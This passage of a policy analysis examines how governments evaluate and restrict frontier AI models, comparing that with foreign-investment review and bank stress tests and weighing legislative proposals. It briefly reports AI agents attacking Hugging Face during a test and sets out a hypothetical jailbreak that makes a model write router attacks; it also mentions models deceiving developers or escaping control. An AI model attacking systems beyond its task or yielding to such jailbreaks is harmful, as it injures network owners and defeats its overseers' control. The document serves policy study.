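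Finally, large companies may ask for binding rules. On 30 November 2026, Amodei repeated his call for mandatory testing and asked for risk assessments that also cover models used only inside companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier. He may be sincere about the danger, but a company that has already accepted costly delays also gains if its competitors have to accept them.

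### What holds governments back

Governments may hesitate to restrict their own companies while foreign ones catch up. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race", and that other countries would not follow American rules. A month earlier Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, had told Axios that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. Kimi K3 strengthened Sacks's argument, but the United States still had the most chips.

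Lobbying can work because some officials already agree with the lobbyists. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes economic and technology advisers who worried about anything that might complicate a launch, and security officials who feared a major cyberattack. After the reported lobbying later that month, the signed order set a period of 30 days, down from 90 in the draft described in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

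Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, because an evaluator that often called for bans might lose access to new models. A foreign evaluator needs the goodwill of another government too, as UK AISI learned in September.

Funding and legal status also affect whether evaluation grows into intervention. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration has weakened the regulatory agencies that now have to do the testing, and that its new interest in safeguards does not repair them. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI still had no permanent legal standing in May, so a president could close or move it without asking Congress. But a tight budget doesn't always prevent intervention, since Lutnick's order to Anthropic needed little more than a letter, not the specialists and computing time that a careful evaluation requires.

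Elections can undo oversight quickly. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the protection of the resulting weights and the results of their own safety tests. The government didn't run these tests itself. The requirement ended when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

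Parts of Biden's order later came back. The Congressional Research Service finds that certain tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. But Trump's order invited developers to cooperate instead of requiring them to report, as Biden's had, so oversight had become less compulsory.

### How foreign-investment review gained its powers

AI oversight is only a few years old, so older oversight regimes are useful comparisons. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. President Ford created it in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were investing heavily in the United States, partly to head off new restrictions that some members of Congress wanted.

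The committee could study an investment but not stop it, and it met only ten times in its first five years. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker. Officials objected, and Fujitsu dropped its bid the following year. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company founded in France, so the objection was mainly to Japanese ownership. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

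Presidents formally used this power only once before 2012 and four times between 2012 and 2018. These figures understate the committee's influence, because companies often drop a deal when they learn the committee objects.

Filing stayed voluntary for decades, but companies had a strong reason to file because the government could undo an unreviewed deal years later, whereas it would normally leave alone a deal the committee had cleared. Companies filed 155 full notices in 2008 and 237 in 2017. In 2018 Congress made filing compulsory for some deals, including certain investments in sensitive technology, with fines of up to the value of the deal for failing to file. Two years later the government exempted many investors from Australia, Britain and Canada from this requirement.

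CFIUS therefore studied deals for 13 years before it was backed by a power to block them, and another 30 years passed before some filings became compulsory. Fear of a foreign rival drove both changes, first Japan and then China. But the reviewers' experience also helped shape the 2018 law. A Treasury official told Congress that year that the committee kept learning of deals that raised similar concerns but fell outside its authority. This supports the idea that officials who look for problems find reasons to want more power, though it took fear of a rival to persuade Congress.

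### How bank stress tests gained and lost force

A bank stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested the 19 largest banks. In May they announced that ten of the banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses. Although the test was a one-off assessment, it had a consequence from the start, because those ten banks had six months to raise the capital or would have to take it from the Treasury.

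Regulators invented the tests in an emergency in 2009, and Congress made them annual in 2010. The next year the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that let it object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks. An objection could stop a large bank from raising its dividend. In March 2014 the Fed objected to the plans of five of 30 banks, including Citigroup, which had enough capital on paper but, in the Fed's view, did not plan well enough for its risks.

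After banks complained about the cost for years, a 2018 law exempted many of them from annual testing. The Fed tested 35 banks that year and 18 the next. It stopped objecting to most banks' planning in 2019, and in 2020 it replaced its remaining power to object with a formula. The test result now helps set how much capital a bank must hold, and a bank that falls below that amount faces automatic limits on payouts. In 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and averaging results over two years, which would make the outcome easier for banks to predict.

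The crisis led to both the tests and the new powers, so the powers can't be attributed entirely to the tests. But the tests determined which banks the Fed stopped. Citigroup would probably have raised its dividend in 2014 if nobody had examined its planning. An evaluation can therefore cause a particular intervention even if it didn't create the power to intervene.

The Fed also had advantages that CAISI lacks. It already supervised the banks, so they could not refuse a test, and it could act on the results itself. When testing is voluntary and a different department holds the power to intervene, a bad result is less likely to lead to an order.

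### The programmes that stayed small

CFIUS and the stress tests are famous partly because they grew. People write fewer histories of programmes that studied a problem for a few years and closed, so any list of well-known cases is likely to exaggerate how often programmes grow. Suppose that 20 out of 100 evaluation programmes gain real powers, and that a researcher hears about half of those but only one in 20 of the others. She would know of ten that grew and four that didn't, and might conclude that about 70% of such programmes grow, rather than 20%.

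Bodies that evaluate or investigate don't always gain the power to intervene. Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology. The office never gained any power over companies, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents since 1967 and still can't give airlines orders, possibly because the Federal Aviation Administration already can, so giving the investigators that power would add little. CAISI might stay a testing body for the same reason, even if Commerce intervened more often.

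### The AI record from 2023 to 2026

The record for the United States looks less like a staircase than either of the older regimes.

| Date | What the US government did | Level | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Obtained safety promises from leading companies | Advises | General alarm about AI |
| October 2023 | Required reports on large training runs and tests | Learns | General alarm about AI |
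| August 2024 | Signed its first testing agreements | Learns | Policy set in 2023 |
| January 2025 | Rescinded the reporting duty | Retreat | New president |
| March 2026 | Designated Anthropic a supply chain risk | Penalises | Dispute over military use |
| May 2026 | Added three developers to its testing agreements | Learns | Probably Mythos |
| 2 June 2026 | Invited developers to submit models for review | Learns | Mythos |
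| 12 June 2026 | Restricted two Anthropic models | Forbids or withdraws | Amazon's report, and distrust of Anthropic |
| Late June 2026 | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Delays or conditions, by request | Unclear |
| 30 June 2026 | Lifted the restriction on Anthropic | Retreat, with promises attached | A better filter, which officials tested |
| July 2026 | Reportedly began to approve who gets new models | Delays or conditions, if true | Concern about hacking |
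| 29 September 2026 | Agreed the White House Accord with six companies | Advises | Incidents and politics |

In June the government invited developers to cooperate, and within ten days it had withdrawn two models. By September it was again asking developers for promises, an approach that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) called a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The United States also made reporting compulsory in 2023, days before it announced its testing institute, so routine testing by that institute can't have caused the requirement.

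The July entry is the hardest to classify. Two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. One said future launches to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that all cooperation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that if the companies need approval for their partner lists, the government has gained control over distribution without legislation.

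Both accounts come from sources CNBC did not name. But *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had already told his staff in June that the government would be approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". This makes the sources' account more believable, although a temporary arrangement for one model is different from a rule for all models.

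If the July reports are right, they also describe the best AI example of Higgs's ratchet. The government lifted its emergency order on Anthropic but reportedly kept a say over who gets new models. It would still have given up some control, since it allowed Fable 5 back on general sale. Confirming a ratchet would require evidence that the government was still approving customers for ordinary launches long after the alarm over Mythos had faded.

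### Evaluation, incident or politics?

None of the American escalations in the table clearly began with a government test. The restriction on Anthropic began with Amazon's report, the supply chain designation with a contract dispute, and the 2023 reporting duty with general alarm. The best candidate is the request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before they made the request. According to Stan, the request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, and no public account indicates whether a CAISI result prompted it.

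The timing also suggests that the intervention did not grow out of evaluation. CAISI and its predecessor had testing agreements for almost 22 months before the Anthropic order, but none of their evaluations is known to have led the government to restrict a model. heise online's *Rethinking at the White House* says the administration had largely sidelined the centre before the change of policy that month. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and within about ten weeks the government had signed new testing agreements, issued an executive order and withdrawn two models.

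Britain has intervened less than the United States. It has not restricted any model, even though UK AISI is better funded and more open than CAISI, which suggests that testing alone does not drive intervention. The comparison is imperfect because the main developers are American. A British order would mostly affect British users, and UK AISI might lose access to later models as a result.

The European Union also doesn't fit the claim that evaluation grows into direct intervention well, because it gained its power to withdraw models through legislation. Its testers may still give the Commission reasons to use that power, as the Fed's tests gave the Fed reasons to use its power over banks.

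### One alarm with two effects

Evaluation and intervention can occur together because alarm about AI causes both. Suppose a government is alarmed in half of years. In an alarmed year, it has an 80% chance of testing models and a 50% chance of restricting one. In a calm year, the chances are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that testing has no effect on whether the government restricts a model.

In this example, 80% of the years with testing were alarmed years, so the government restricted a model in 41% of them (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%). It did so in only 14% of the years without testing. Testing would therefore appear to make intervention about three times as likely, even though it has no effect here. The numbers are made up, but the United States may well have been in this position in 2026, since alarm about Mythos led to both the new testing and the government's readiness to act.

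Evaluation may still have helped spread the alarm. Lawfare notes that outside tests supported Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, though some people dismissed the company's decision to withhold the model as publicity. UK AISI's published results were among the evidence available that April. Officials can more easily act on a developer's warning once an independent tester has confirmed it. A test that found much weaker abilities might have reassured them, and no one would have recorded that a restriction had been avoided.

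On this evidence, evaluation probably makes intervention somewhat more likely when officials are already worried, because the results give them credible reasons to act and show which model warrants concern. It also gives them a way to end an intervention, as CAISI's tests of Fable 5's new filter did. There is little evidence that regular testing by itself moves a state up the levels. The United States tested models for almost two years without restricting any, and Britain still hasn't restricted one.

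The White House could help settle the question by publishing the dates when officials received test results for GPT-5.6 and when they asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. If officials already had a worrying result from CAISI and cited it in their request, that would be the first good example of an evaluation that led the government to hold back a model.

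## Which design choices decide how much influence the state has?

Two governments can run the same test on the same model and have very different influence over its developer, depending on the rules around the test. One may only be able to send the company its findings, while the other can order the model off the market immediately. The United States had few such rules in June 2026. Five days after officials shut down Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the government had shown it could stop a model. But it had not settled who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it or how the public would know that officials had good grounds.

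### Who sets the threshold, and for which risks?

A threshold determines which models the state examines. Under the June order, the NSA's director applies a classified threshold, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. This flexibility helps when models improve quickly. But a developer can't dispute a threshold it has never seen, and officials could lower it to review a company they dislike.

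A public threshold restrains officials, but developers can design around it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes public criteria that an agency would review at least once a year. The criteria would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich developer with little revenue so far, which the revenue thresholds in state laws miss.

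Developers can also gain influence by helping to write the tests. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which CAISI would develop some of its methods with developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI also defines what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. The government can't easily do without the developers' expertise, so she suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

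Each risk a law covers gives officials another reason to intervene. If the law covers only hacking, they can't use it against a chatbot for its political answers, but they also can't use it to stop a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A broad law may also cover dangers that nobody can measure yet. Khan says nobody can yet measure two of the four areas in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and self-improvement.

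Small details in a bill can exclude the case that legislators had in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the attack.

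### Who receives a bad result, and what follows?

Under the White House Accord, auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's board, while Illinois's law requires the company to publish a redacted report. The state learns more if auditors must report to it directly, and findings are harder to suppress when several recipients have them. But a description of a working jailbreak can help criminals, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

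Secrecy protects the public from dangerous knowledge, but it can also hide officials' mistakes or abuses of power. The government could reduce this conflict by keeping the method of attack separate from the record of what officials decided. Only the engineers fixing a flaw and a few cleared testers need the exact prompt. The public can safely learn that someone reported a serious flaw, when officials heard about it, and what they did in response. The technical details could also come out after a fix, as often happens with ordinary software flaws.

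Information gives the state little influence if no one has to act on it. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself what to do. Khan thinks this makes the mandatory evaluation close to advisory.

Anthropic's framework lists stronger consequences. An agency could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. A ban on further releases would give American officials a middle step between complaining and shutting down a product. Customers could keep using existing models, and the developer would still have a strong reason to fix the problem. But the ban wouldn't help if the danger came from one of those existing models.

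### Does silence at the deadline mean release or delay?

Suppose an agency has enough staff for two 30-day reviews at a time, and three developers submit models in the same week. If developers may release a model when the agency misses its deadline, the third model goes on sale on day 30 without a review. If they must wait for the agency's decision, the third developer waits until day 60 because the agency is short of staff.

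OpenAI's blueprint would allow a model's release if CAISI missed its deadline. So would the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Khan objects that automatic release makes a review weakest when the agency is busiest. She suggests either matching the agency's funding to its workload or allowing a limited extension. Automatic release would also let a hostile administration end the reviews in practice by cutting the agency's staff.

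If a model's release is automatically delayed when officials miss a deadline, they could block it by doing nothing, and the developer would find it hard to challenge the delay because officials had made no decision. Other industries use both this rule and its opposite, which lets a company proceed once the deadline passes. American companies can usually complete a merger when the waiting period ends, unless officials go to court, but a drug company must wait for approval even if the regulator is late.

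The default when the state doesn't respond could depend on whether a mistaken release is reversible. A developer can switch off a model that customers use through its servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The default could therefore be to release the first kind of model and delay the second.

### Who decides, and do they treat developers alike?

A technical institute is best placed to judge the evidence and publish it, but other departments may ignore it. A security agency has classified information and staff with security clearances. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. But outsiders can't easily check a security agency's work, and it may want to use the models it judges. The White House can coordinate departments within hours, but political grudges are most likely to affect decisions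 there.

Splitting the work would reduce these problems. An institute could establish what a model can do, and another body could decide how to respond and explain any disagreement with the institute.

Khan also questions whether private assessors should do the technical work. The US government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for it to check itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might start sooner and wouldn't depend on developers for fees. Khan expects salaries for scarce experts to limit government testing more than computing power would, even with the extra funding a draft House bill would have given CAISI.

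Unequal treatment gives officials influence over every developer, because each must worry about staying in their favour. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models but only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The public can't tell whether the facts justified the difference. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and bar it from treating a developer better or worse for unrelated reasons.

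Anthropic has an interest in such a rule, but every developer would benefit from it. But no two models are identical, so an official can nearly always find a difference that seems to justify a harsher decision. Fair comparisons would require officials to publish their reasons both when they intervene and when they decide not to.

### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

A government may need to act within hours if criminals are already using a flaw, so a full hearing before every order would be too slow. But a hearing months later wouldn't help a company that had already lost its customers.

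Anthropic's framework suggests provisional orders for imminent catastrophic risks, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. With a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department could still have restricted Fable 5 on 12 June but would have had to persuade a judge by 19 June. The actual controls lasted until 30 June. A judge with a week to study classified evidence might defer to the government, but officials would still have had to pick one of the different explanations they gave for the order and defend it.

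The state's influence also depends on whether its powers expire. The White House issued the June order without an expiry date, although any president can revoke it. An expiry date in a statute would make Congress review how officials had used a power before renewing it, but a useful power could lapse because Congress was deadlocked on something else. The draft Great American AI Act included a time limit, but it applied to the preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

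### One flaw under four regimes

Suppose that in 2028, with the rules unchanged since late 2026, a large American developer releases a model that is very good at hacking. The developer has signed the White House Accord and the European code, and the NSA examined the model before release. A week later, an outside researcher tells the company about a prompt that gets past the filters and gets the model to write working attacks on a common type of router. Nobody has used the prompt to cause harm yet.

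Executive Order 14409 gives the developer no steps to follow after release, because its review takes place beforehand. The developer may tell the government about a problem found then, and officials may ask for a fix. To force one, they must use a power from outside the order, such as export controls.

Under the accord, the company's internal team should notice that the filters have failed and get them repaired. The outside auditor should eventually report the failure to the board committee, but might barely mention it without a common audit standard.

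Illinois requires a report within 72 hours only if the flaw is a "critical safety incident". Before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group summarised it as covering any incident that signals a materially greater catastrophic risk. Officials who read it that broadly would expect a report. The flaw would probably not count under California's narrower wording, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, because in this case a user deceived the model.

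The researcher could also report the flaw to the state, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says members of the public can report incidents too. Otherwise, officials might first learn of it from the annual audit, many months later, if the auditor thought it was relevant to compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must keep that audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help anyone investigating a later attack.

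In the EU, a flaw that has caused no harm is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act. But under the code, the developer should update its report on the model and send it to the AI Office if the flaw undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An official panel of independent scientists can also alert the office. The Commission could then test the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, under threat of a fine.

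| | Who learns of the flaw | When | Who may act | What the developer can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Anyone the developer chooses to tell | No deadline | Nobody under the order; officials may use other powers | Nothing under the order; an export-control letter only on narrow grounds |
| White House Accord | The company's staff, auditor and board committee | No deadline | The company | Nothing, because officials make no decision |
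| Illinois | State officials, if it is a critical safety incident; otherwise perhaps the auditor | Within 72 hours, or at the next annual audit | The attorney general, who can seek a fine | The alleged violation and the fine |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | When the developer updates its report or the panel raises an alert | The Commission, which can seek a restriction or withdrawal | The Commission's findings before a fine, then the fine in the EU's Court of Justice |

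None of the three American regimes guarantees that a federal official will learn about the flaw, and none lets anyone take the model off the market if the developer refuses to fix it. Fable 5 did go offline the day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a flaw to the White House, but only because officials used a power that is not part of the order's review process.

The US government's formal rules may not stop a careless AI developer, while its emergency powers could let officials punish a company they dislike. A clear power to act would deal with the first problem. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, treat companies equally and allow a quick appeal would reduce the risk of abuse. These requirements need not delay an emergency order if they take effect a few days after it.

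### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past a model's filters. Each private regulator would develop its own rules and technology to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which, so the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

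Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the state would set the goals and leave the methods to private regulators. They think governments lack the money, speed and specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. A private regulator could pay industry salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that miss their targets. This works for harms that happen often enough to count, but less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1%, while a lax one lets it rise to 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the good regulator and about 60% under the lax one (0.95^10), so the government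 could learn little from a clean record about which kind it had licensed.

The government could instead measure things that happen more often, such as how quickly developers fix reported jailbreaks, and run its own surprise tests. It would then need many of the experts the proposal was meant to make unnecessary, though perhaps fewer than if it regulated every developer directly.

### Verification organisations and legal protection

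Fathom's proposal for licensed auditors, known as independent verification organisations, offers developers some protection from lawsuits as an incentive. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a similar bargain, in which certified developers are protected from certain claims over their customers' misuse of a model. The state gains influence by offering something developers want, even if it cannot stop a release.

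Broad liability protection for certified developers disadvantages people harmed by their models. In the router example, if criminals had shut down a hospital's network, the hospital might be unable to recover its losses from the developer. The developer would also have less reason to do more than the certificate required. Neither of the two companies that have published detailed plans wants such broad protection. Anthropic's framework says that compliance should not bring immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours.

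Supporters can reply that few developers will volunteer for strict checks without a reward, and that suing over an AI-assisted attack is slow and uncertain anyway. A weaker protection would answer part of the objection. A court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let the hospital prove otherwise, for instance by showing that the company ignored the researcher's warning.

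### A legal power to block releases

Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei called for mandatory testing in June and said that if models failed, "their release should be blocked or reversed".

Anthropic's framework offers legislators several ways to limit this power. One would let the agency act only if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, which would protect developers from an official's hunch but could also prevent the agency from acting on secret intelligence that the evaluators had not seen.

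In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a narrower test for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about such a danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt the model on its own.

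| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI could only advise | Not applicable |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, because release would generally depend on following its recommendations | Before release or after a major change |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After an incident with a system in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before or after release, if the danger is imminent |

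In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The word "imminent" could make Anthropic's version too weak. Suppose the router flaw has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, and a suspension would cost $100 million. The expected damage is $400 million, which is more than the suspension would cost. But a judge might well refuse to call a 2% chance an imminent danger, and the bill would have removed the other routes to a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

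Anthropic would also benefit from a ban on the kind of order that shut down its own models. However, the existing power has vague grounds and little judicial review, and the bill would replace it with one that developers could understand in advance. Congress could fix the bill's weakness by letting the judge weigh the size of the harm against its probability, or by adding the provisional orders from Anthropic's June framework.

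The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state rules only if the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. A company spokesperson said the bill represents those proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Critics could reasonably object that a power limited to imminent danger falls short of the proposals.

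### No power to block

Others, including OpenAI in its blueprint, would give the state no power to block a model. A government that can forbid a release can also keep useful tools from hospitals and network defenders, favour one company over another or demand political concessions. Khan criticises OpenAI's plan but accepts that there is a legitimate liberal reason to avoid a single government censor.

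She objects that the plan relies on disclosure and lawsuits, which can't undo a catastrophe. Opponents of a blocking power can reply that developers usually fix flaws quickly because customers and investors expect it, and that officials can warn the public if they don't. This is a good answer when everyone agrees that a flaw is serious, but Anthropic and the government did not agree in June, and a public warning about Fable 5 might also have helped criminals find the flaw.

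Declining to create a new power to block models leaves existing powers, such as export controls, in place. *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, called the June action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, partly because officials used export controls to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Anyone who opposes all government power to block models would therefore also have to persuade Congress to restrict the use of export controls.

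Modest bills have been the most likely to pass so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the state bills that became law mostly followed what companies already did, while the most ambitious failed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI safety bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With the majorities that Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

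If Congress created a power to block models in 2027, the administration that restricted Anthropic would be the first to use it. Legislators who fear both dangerous models and political favouritism therefore have a strong reason to write the grounds for blocking a model, the right of appeal and the expiry date into the law.
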